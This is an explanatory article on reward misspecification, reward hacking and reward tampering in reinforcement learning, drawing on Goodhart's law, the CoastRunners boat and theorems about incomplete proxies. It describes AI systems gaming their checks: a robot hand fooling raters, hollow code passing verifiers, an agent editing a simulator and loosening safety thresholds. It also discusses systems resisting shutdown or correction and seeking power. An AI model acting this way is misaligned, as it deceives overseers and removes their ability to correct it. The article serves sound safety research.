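# Can the reward given to an AI system be made robust to hacking, and why do misspecified rewards cause harm?

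## What turns a system's behaviour into a reward, and where can that go wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used the method to build champion-level players of Go and poker, to control plasma in fusion reactors and, more recently, to teach language models mathematics and programming. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the hope is that if reward arrives only after a system has done what people wanted, a system that learns to collect reward will end up doing what people want. But if reward also arrives at other times, training makes the behaviour that preceded it more common too.

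### States, actions and returns

The literature calls the acting system an agent. At each step the agent is in some state, which consists of whatever about the situation affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by trained systems, gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets a positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and a negative reward for breaking it.

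The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the state and gives each possible action a probability. The total reward that a policy collects over a run is the return, usually written

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return.

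The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a function that assigns rewards. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) question the model's strong assumption that the designer can attach a reward to each state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task.

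How does training make rewarded behaviour more likely? Take an agent with just two actions, A and B, which pay $r_A$ and $r_B$. It picks A with probability $p$, so its expected reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$. A common family of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, adjusts the network in whichever direction raises this quantity fastest. If the adjustable setting is the log-odds of choosing A, the slope is

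$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

When A gets a higher reward than B, the slope is positive and the agent chooses A more often. The formula depends only on the two rewards and on how often the agent currently chooses each action. It has no term for what the actions are, or for whether A gets a higher reward because it does the job better or because the scoring is flawed.

### The reward interpreter

In the mathematical model, the reward comes from the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that nobody takes this quite literally, since even the score of a board game "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors. We will call whatever does this computation the reward interpreter. It takes in evidence about what the system did and outputs a number. It may be a hand-written program, a set of tests, a learned model or a person.

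Hand-written programs work best where a score already exists. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts Atari games, which come with a score, with tasks such as answering emails or running a business, which don't. For those tasks, the designer has to build a score from things a machine can measure. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, uses the example of driving. No perfect definition of driving exists, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so the designer can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. However, a reward that comes only at the end of an accident-free trip gives very little guidance along the way, so designers often add a more frequent one. A popular choice is minus the squared distance to the destination, $-\lVert x - x_d\rVert^2$, but an agent trained with it to get through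 a maze may learn to walk around the outside of the maze.

In programming and mathematics, the reward usually comes from tests. A test suite runs the model's code, or a checker compares the model's final answer with the right one. These checks can be exploited because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it and made up the working. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) remark in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people often assume such checks are safe from exploitation because they are objective.

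When no test is adequate, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, and the network learns a score $r$ such that the probability of people preferring output 1 to output 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score then replaces human judgement on many outputs that no person reads. Wang and colleagues worry that traits that tended to accompany approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, earn a high score by themselves. Some developers skip the human comparisons and use a language model as the judge, in which case the reward has the same blind spots as that model. Test suites, hand-written programs, reward models and language-model judges are all graders, meaning automatic interpreters.

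Finally, a human overseer can give or approve the reward directly. The overseer can judge tasks that nobody knows how to specify, but only slowly and only from what they can see.

Each of these produces a proxy reward, which is the score that training raises. It differs from the intended reward, which is the score the designers would give if they could observe everything and had unlimited time to think.

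### One reward, from the office floor to the training update

Amodei and colleagues use the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose its owner wants a clean office, and the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess. The reward begins with the state of the office, part of which a camera captures in an image. A program looks for messes in the image and outputs a number, which the training procedure uses to update the policy. Something can go wrong at each of these points.

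A robot rewarded for a clean office can keep mess out of its camera's image by closing its eyes or covering the mess with something opaque. The program that checks the image then correctly reports no mess, but the office is as dirty as before. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to goals that an agent can only partly observe. They note that, in principle, some reward function defined on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. In practice, such a function often has to track complicated dependencies over long periods and is prohibitively hard to use, so designers settle for rewards based on what the camera shows.

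Even if the camera works and the program has no bugs, the criterion for reward can be wrong. If the owner rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, the robot can make messes in order to clean them. If the owner notices that cleaning an office well uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. A criterion can also cause harm by leaving something out. If the reward covers only messes, the robot loses nothing by breaking a vase in its path, and it will probably knock the vase over if that saves time.

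The scoring program runs on a computer, and a sufficiently capable robot might reach that computer and rewrite the program or the stored score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement-learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, whereas the machine that stores a general-purpose agent's rewards is inside it. Amodei and colleagues conclude that no one can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an objective, because some sequences of actions physically replace the implementation. An office robot with a mop could not replace it. Everitt and colleagues use formal models to study whether a more capable agent would have reason to do so.

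Lastly, suppose the owner stops using the program and scores the office in person each evening. The robot can now push the mess under the rug, or stay out of sight when people are around so that they can't tell it about new messes. Trained systems have done similar things. A robot hand at OpenAI hovered between an object and the camera, so that it looked to its human raters as if it had grasped the object. Amodei and colleagues are particularly concerned about having a human in the reward loop because it gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

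The training update can teach a system the wrong goal even if every reward is correct. This happens when the system learns a goal that matches the reward throughout training but differs from it in other situations. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann discuss this danger for future general-purpose systems.

### Misspecification, hacking and tampering

Writers on the subject use several overlapping words for these failures, and it helps to fix three of them.

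Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy reward and the intended reward. It is a property of the interpreter and exists before the robot moves. Wang and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition, in which a proxy is misspecified only if it ranks outputs differently from the intended reward. This definition has some merit, since a proxy that doubled every intended score would give very different numbers but still favour the same behaviour.

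Reward hacking is behaviour that gains proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the intended goal. The robot that empties the bleach into the drain is hacking its reward. A reward can therefore be misspecified without being hacked, if no policy ever exploits it.

Reward tampering is hacking that changes the reward process. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from "gaming" a reward function, which leaves the function unchanged. They divide tampering into tampering with the function, such as rewriting the scoring program or corrupting the feedback that trains it, and tampering with the function's input, such as covering the camera. The line between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp, since hiding a mess under the rug could count as changing the office or as changing the evidence about it, but the distinction affects what a designer should do. A better criterion would stop the bleach-pouring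 but not a robot that can edit the scoring program, because that robot can replace a flawless criterion as easily as a bad one.

### The boat in the lagoon

These cleaning robots are a thought experiment. The best-known real case is a boat in a video game, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, and most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

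OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The score counter worked and the agent altered nothing, so this is hacking without tampering, and the fault lay entirely in the criterion. OpenAI's researchers had used a ready-made score, the kind that makes games attractive for research, rather than writing their own formula. No one was harmed, and one agent in one game is little evidence of how often this happens. A designer should be more concerned that the score was misleading as a benchmark, since anyone who looked only at it would have recorded the agent as a better racer than people.

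DeepMind (2020) treats the target points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns every state a fixed value $\Phi$ and gives the agent $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. If $\Phi$ measures progress along the course and, for simplicity, $\gamma$ equals 1, a boat that circles back to where it started loses as much shaping reward as it gains, so the lap adds nothing to its total. The CoastRunners targets, however, reappeared and gave the boat more points on every lap.

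### The learner as an adversary

Amodei and colleagues argue that such episodes have general causes beyond careless design. One is that the learner is in effect an adversary of its own reward function. This requires no malice, because the training procedure searches for whatever raises the reward, and exploiting a flaw in the interpreter raises it as well as doing the task properly does, often with less effort. The reward function, meanwhile, is typically static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. The same problem can arise outside reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, that was meant to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

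Dharna and colleagues have since gathered 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, 16 of them newly documented and told first-hand. Because the cases were chosen for being surprising, the collection cannot be used to estimate how common hacking is. It does illustrate that the same search that finds loopholes can also find good solutions nobody expected. One such solution was "Move 37", a highly unconventional move that helped AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, win a game in its 2016 match with Lee Sedol. A designer who suppressed every unexpected solution would lose the good ones too.

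In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), Daniel Dewey proposed that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that bring out the desired behaviour becomes both harder and more important. It becomes more important because a system with more freedom to act can do more damage with a bad policy. Amodei and colleagues explain why it becomes harder by comparing reward hacks to software bugs. The chance of bugs rises steeply with a program's complexity, and the chance that a workable hack exists rises in the same way with the agent's complexity and the range of strategies open to it. An agent may also have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, which they suggest may be why reward hacking had received so little study by 2016. Dewey's principle describes a tendency and is not a theorem,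 but Wang and colleagues order the hacks of current language models in much the same way, from padding answers to rewriting the tests, and link the progression to growing capability.

### Errors, and whether anything finds them

Dewey's principle runs together two questions that are better asked separately: does the interpreter have errors, and will the optimiser find them?

A designer can look for errors in a reward function without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) presents eight simple sanity checks for flaws in reward functions and applies them to published research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Such checks can show that a reward is wrong in some situations, but not whether a given car, trained in a given simulator, will ever encounter them.

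That depends on the search. In the two-action example above, a small training step changes $p$, the probability of action A, in proportion to $p^2(1-p)^2(r_A - r_B)$. Suppose A is an exploit that earns slightly more reward than doing the task as intended. Then $p$ grows about 640 times faster when the agent already chooses A half the time than when it chooses A one time in a hundred, and it doesn't grow at all if the agent never tries A. So a flaw in an interpreter can have no visible effect for a long stretch of training before the agent quickly learns to exploit it. This happens sooner if the system starts out more likely to try the exploit, perhaps because it has read about similar ones.

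The targets in the CoastRunners lagoon reappeared for human players too. Clark and Amodei expected the vast majority of people to try to finish the course, and thought an agent trained to imitate people would do the same.

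## Why does maximising a slightly wrong reward lead to harm?

The boat in CoastRunners did not finish its race, but it did no damage outside the game. Imperfect rewards might usually have results like this, which disappoint the designers but leave nobody worse off. An argument that imperfect rewards cause harm has to explain why optimising the proxy reward would make things worse than they were at the start.

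### Goodhart's law

Explanations usually start with a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him, a pattern found in data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with a campaign against rats in French-colonial Hanoi, which paid a bounty for each tail on the assumption that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and supply more tails.

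In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which of the two occurs depends on how common very large errors in the measure are.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They imagine a regulator who can't observe the true goal, so accepts only options whose measured score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold corresponds to optimising harder.

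**Regressional.** Suppose each option has an intended value $V$ and the measure adds an error $E$, where $V$ and $E$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The regulator sees only the sum and picks an option that scores 4. Because $V$ and $E$ have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, each has an expected value of 2. So half of the impressive score is error. In general,

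$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+E=s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of the value and the error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the score splits like this. Extreme values of a normal variable become rare very quickly: of the cases at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above it. The least improbable way to get a high total is therefore a medium amount of each part.

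This is disappointing but not yet harmful. An option that scores 6 has an expected value of 3, so selecting for higher scores still helps. The option that scored 4 has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being worth less than zero, which is the average value of all options. When the distributions are normal, expected value grows with the score, although the gap between score and value grows too. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* concludes that optimising for a measure, however weakly, makes missing the target more likely, which is right here about the gap.

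*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the correction halves every score, which fixes the regulator's expectations without changing the choice. A regulator who skips the correction can still be harmed by relying on the uncorrected score. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, so someone who pays 3 for it loses 1 on average. The correction changes the choice only when some options have noisier scores than others. For example, an option that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, while one that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5.

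**Extremal.** Selection can also push the system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, the measure was fitted to too narrow a range of data. For example, a farmer might gain $x - x^2/20$ from $x$ bags of fertiliser but have only ever tried one or two bags. Those gave gains of 0.95 and 1.8, so the gain seems to rise almost in proportion to the number of bags. But it peaks at 10 bags, returns to zero at 20 and reaches $-15$ at 30. In the other case, the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when the wind blows harder than a wind gauge can register.

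Unlike the regressional mechanism, this one can leave the farmer worse off than using no fertiliser at all. But this happens only if the optimiser can reach the untested region and the true value falls there instead of levelling off.

In the **causal** case, a measure may correlate with the goal without causing it. A teacher who changes a student's grade raises the measure without teaching the student anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Raising such a measure mostly wastes effort, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may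 slow the wind enough to invalidate the model.

In the **adversarial** case, a second agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a story they treat as possibly apocryphal, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the reward, and the number of cobras ended up higher than before. In their model of this "cobra effect", an incentive makes the agent care about the measure, and the agent then finds some cause of the measure that the regulator had assumed was fixed. This fits reinforcement learning fairly directly, with the designer as regulator and the reward as the bounty. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said that adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments, because its models weren't capable enough for such strategies, and warned that its measured curves might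 break down once models were.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme to coding agents. Its example of the regressional variant is an agent that may write fast but unmaintainable code when told to make a program fast. Its examples of the extremal variant are tests that run every line but check nothing, which result from maximising test coverage, and 2,243 recorded runs in which hollow implementations passed the verifier. A hollow implementation could just as well count as causal, since it raises the measure without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

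Goodhart's law does not by itself guarantee that maximising a proxy lowers the true value. *All I know is Goodhart* illustrates this with a system rewarded for producing pieces of metal. If people want usable nails, the reward is a bad proxy. But if the true value were twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of usable nails, maximising the same proxy would raise the true value enormously, even though the proxy would still be wrong. Nobody has such preferences, and people who invoke Goodhart's law generally rule them out without saying so.

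Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, similarly argues that we fear such results because we know something about the true reward that we haven't managed to include. He describes a robot that is unsure which of two squares it should spend its time in. Suppose it has ten turns, assigns probability 0.6 to the left square being correct, and can ignore travel time. If every turn in the correct square is worth 1, spending all ten on the left has an expected value of 6, compared with 5 for an even split, so the extreme policy is correct. If the value is instead the square root of the number of turns in the correct square, staying on the left has an expected value of 1.90, compared with 2.24 for an even split. Whether the extreme policy is a mistake therefore depends on whether returns diminish, and if the designer knew that they did, the error was leaving this out of the reward.

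### What the objective leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes a more specific route to harm. When a system optimises a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

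An optimiser may push hard on a variable that its objective doesn't mention because that variable is usually linked to ones it does. If lowering the unmentioned variable frees up even a little of something useful, the objective improves slightly with no penalty, so the optimiser keeps going until nothing is left to take. If the variable had no connection to the objective, the optimiser would have no reason to move it. Russell's claim that this happens "often" therefore implies that the things we value often compete for the same resources.

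Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this in a model where a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of these attributes the world can have at once. The human gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

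In a small example, the world has two attributes, $a$ and $b$, and $a+b$ can be at most 10. The true value is $\ln a + \ln b$, but the proxy is $a$ alone. The world starts at $a=b=1$, and the robot uses up spare resources before it takes anything from $b$.

| State $(a, b)$ | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 9.99 | −2.30 |

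At first the robot is helpful, because it turns idle resources into $a$ without touching $b$. After $(9,1)$ it can raise $a$ only by cutting $b$, and each further cut lowers the true value more than the last one did. Between the second row and the last, the proxy rises by 11 percent while the true value drops from 2.20 to −2.30. An owner who watched only the proxy would miss this drop, because the proxy rises at every step.

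One of the theorem's two conditions is that, for every level of value $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one. Roughly, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The example satisfies this condition exactly if we measure each attribute by its logarithm. The condition would fail if the true value were $a + b$ and $b could go negative. The robot could then trade $b$ for $a$ without limit while the total stayed at 10, so the incomplete proxy would do no damage.

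The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. If $b$ could not drop below 0.5, the robot would stop at $(9.5, 0.5)$, which is worth 1.56 and is still better than the start. The owner ends up worse off than at the start only if $b$ can fall below about 0.10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness, fully optimising any incomplete proxy that increases with its own attributes brings value down to $u$ or lower, however low $u$ is, if an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, so no weaker condition on the value function and the constraint would give the same guarantee. Compactness holds, for example, when value and cost are both sums over the attributes, the cost of each attribute never becomes negligible, and each attribute matters less and less relative to its cost as it increases.

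In the paper's example, a system recommends content online. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer uses revenue and engagement as the proxy. As the system maximises this proxy, the true value first rises, then levels off and falls. The same eventual loss occurs for every pair of attributes the designer might have picked, so choosing a different pair would not have helped.

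These results concern a robot that optimises its proxy completely and a human who never intervenes. They don't show how likely an extreme disaster is. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that no existing paper on Goodhart's law, including the one that produced these results, directly addresses which models would be informative about human extinction.

Giving the proxy diminishing returns by replacing $a$ with $\ln a$ changes nothing here, because the robot still gets more reward at $a = 9.99$ than at $a = 9.9$. A cap would help more. If the proxy stopped rising at $a = 8$, the robot would have no reason to take anything from $b$, and it could stop at $(8, 1)$ with a true value of 2.08. However, $(8, 0.001)$ would earn the same proxy reward, so a cap removes the incentive to reduce $b$ but gives the robot no incentive to preserve it.

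Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. The first is a robot that leaves every attribute not mentioned in the proxy as it found it. Such a robot would halt at $(9, 1)$, and in the model any increase in a suitably chosen proxy would then also increase true utility. However, it is hard to get a robot to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to update the proxy during use. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and either changes the proxy or switches the robot off. An attribute's sensitivity is the value that a little more of it adds, relative to what it uses up. In the example the sensitivities are $1/a$ and $1/b$, so at $(9,1)$ the neglected attribute $b$ has nine times the sensitivity of $a$. If the human switched the proxy to $b$ at that point, the robot would move back towards $(5,5)$, where the value peaks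 at 3.22, and the human should stop it there.

Choosing the most sensitive attributes in this way provably improves matters at every step, under several conditions. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this serves the proxy. If it might destroy things for no gain, the human gets the best guarantee by switching it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and it must not interfere with the human's ability to update. The model further assumes that the human sees the whole state and can tell which attributes currently matter most. That seems demanding in the recommendation case, where the designers left out community well-being because they could hardly measure it.

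### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

In the two-attribute example, a designer could add $b$ to the proxy. Designers often repair rewards this way. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that changing the objective typically fixes them. But they argue that such repairs will stop working for sufficiently capable agents with a fixed "consequentialist" objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them.

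Their argument compares two robots that are ignorant in different ways. The first is a humanoid with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but safe. The second is superintelligent and skilfully maximises a randomly generated reward function. It would rearrange the world into whatever happened to score highly, and the result would probably look nothing like the world we know. They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the performance of these two robots. They therefore attribute the danger to extraordinary competence, and expect random or simple behaviour to be harmless.

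How much must a designer convey to lift the skilful robot above that threshold? Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the proxy and $V^\dagger$ for the threshold, and let $\epsilon$ be an upper estimate of the value that comes from maximising a random reward. The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of bits of information that the proxy must carry about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right].$$

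The bracket grows as it becomes harder to pick out one safe outcome. The number $p$ is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to attain. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need a contingency plan with roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes.

For a coding agent that runs software for a business, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, according to the paper, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound can be much lower. It is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, when $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ is one in a million. The terabytes describe an entire outcome, whereas the formula counts only the bits needed to find a safe one, and that number is small unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends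 on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem takes as an input.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. This is the assumption most open to doubt, because people and trained networks do generalise about what is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes in the same cluster share a reward. They argue that clustering helps little if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and they leave richer forms of generalisation to later work.

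One paper describes how a misspecified reward might cause harm when an agent maintains the code for an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Because most outages come from protective shutdowns, it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the paper argues that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

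One way to reduce the harm is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that balances its proxy reward against a penalty for moving away from harmless default behaviour. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can beat the default if the penalty is strong enough, and call this "Goldilocks' Law". The result guarantees that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, but a designer who already has a proxy can't use it to work out how far to optimise. In the table above, the right place to stop was $(9,1)$, but the designer couldn't have identified it from the proxy alone. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the good it can do. They suggest that continually updating the objective might avoid this trade-off, though their theory doesn't cover it.

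### Power and freedom from correction

People can update a wrong objective only while the system allows it. According to the instrumental argument, which Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro helped develop, a capable system with a wrong objective would tend to resist such updates. It needn't value power or survival for their own sake. Money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for almost any goal. Staying switched on and keeping its current goal are useful too, because a system that people shut down or retrain will usually achieve less of that goal.

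Most objectives favour actions that keep more options open. As a toy example, suppose a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it and choose among three others. If someone assigned rewards to the four outcomes at random, there would be a three in four chance that the best one required avoiding shutdown. If avoiding shutdown gave the system 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance would be 99 in 100.

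This complicates the remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because human control is itself something that people value and that an objective can easily leave out. If $b$ in the example stood for the owner's ability to change the proxy, the robot would be using up what the remedy requires. The argument assumes that the system is capable enough to succeed. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* compares the idea of just switching off such a system to beating the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

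The main objection is that counting objectives is little help in working out which one a particular system has, because developers don't pick rewards at random. The argument also applies only to systems that choose actions for the sake of future states of the world. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works like the human brain, illustrates this limit with a thought experiment in *Reward Function Design*. A diner keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, and then another cent to swap it back. This wastes money if the diner cares only about which pizza ends up on the table, but it is sensible if the diner enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. An agent with preferences about how events unfold, as well as how they end, could in principle behave in any way at all, including leaving people in charge.

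Byrnes sketches an agent that scores its plans both on how many paperclips they will eventually produce and on whether humans remain in control. The second criterion has to cover the whole course of the plan, because an agent that only wanted humans to end up in control could disempower them now and hand power back much later. Still, he expects powerful systems to care at least partly about the distant future, and he criticises people who think we can build ones that never do. Marklund and colleagues note that rewarding results without regard to method is also what would let a system do things its designers don't know how to do. So the objection weakens the inference from most objectives to a particular system, but it doesn't remove the worry.

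Another reply is that a system with diminishing returns to resources has little to gain from seizing power. A reader's comment on *Reward Function Design* proposes training agents to have constant absolute risk aversion, for which the standard formula is a utility of $1 - e^{-w}$ for resources $w$. An agent with $w = 3$ already has a utility of 0.95, and more resources can never raise that above 1. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it would attempt one only if its chance of success were above 95 percent. An agent with linear utility that stood to gain 1,000 would attempt one if its chance were above 0.3 percent. Risk aversion could therefore deter systems that would probably fail, but it offers much less protection against a system that is nearly certain to succeed. The proposal also assumes that training can instil the intended attitude to risk.

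### Do better reward functions exist?

All of these arguments start from a flawed objective. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that researchers have hardly looked for better objectives. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to maximising it. Yet a small change in the reward can have an enormous effect. If AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, received +1 for losing instead of winning, the same training would make it superhuman at losing.

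Byrnes argues that a negative reward for lying is in practice the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds good and the second sounds bad, because the reward function responds only to the lies it detects. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on actions and other externally visible facts, and he thinks nearly every reward function in the literature is behaviorist. He expects such rewards to eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for opportunities to misbehave.

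Byrnes is hopeful because he thinks the human brain is also a reinforcement learner, with a built-in reward function under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports this view and describes the brain as a learning system plus a mostly hardwired "steering" system that determines what the learning system learns. Byrnes says human rewards lead to compassion and respect for norms, "at least, sometimes". He infers that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents, and that researchers could study how the human one works.

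Byrnes thinks the answer is that human social rewards respond to thoughts as well as events. People feel a little pride when they merely imagine a friend approving of them, and they can feel bad about a faraway friend because they believe the friend is suffering. In his example, a simple reward function can detect a spider in view but not one that a person only knows is nearby. If the reward depended on vision alone, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, as the cleaning robot does to avoid seeing the mess. He proposes that a predictor in the brain learns which thoughts accompany seeing a spider and triggers the bad feeling for those thoughts too, so closing one's eyes brings no relief.

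This is a hypothesis about neuroscience, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any single number, however well designed, could remain safe when a very capable system optimises it heavily. The commenter would rely more on constraints, pretraining and the ability to inspect a system's reasoning. The human case doesn't settle this, because no human optimises nearly as hard as the systems the commenter has in mind.

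Social rewards also vary between people. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes said that sociopaths have basically very weak social rewards, though some may still have a strong, separate drive for dominance. If so, a designer who copied the human reward function imperfectly might get an agent that wants to dominate others without caring what they think. He says nobody knows the right reward function for an AI system.

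## Does any imperfect reward resist hacking?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage depends on conditions on what people value and how far the neglected attributes can fall. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out what would make a proxy that is wrong in some details safe to optimise in any environment, and proved that no such proxy exists if the agent can choose among all policies.

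Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, such as the proxy and the intended reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable. This is automatically true if the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. A useful imperfect proxy would have to be unhackable without meeting either condition.

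The definition covers every pair of policies, including ones that training might never produce. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. They mention an agent in a simulated running task that learned to cartwheel, which beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

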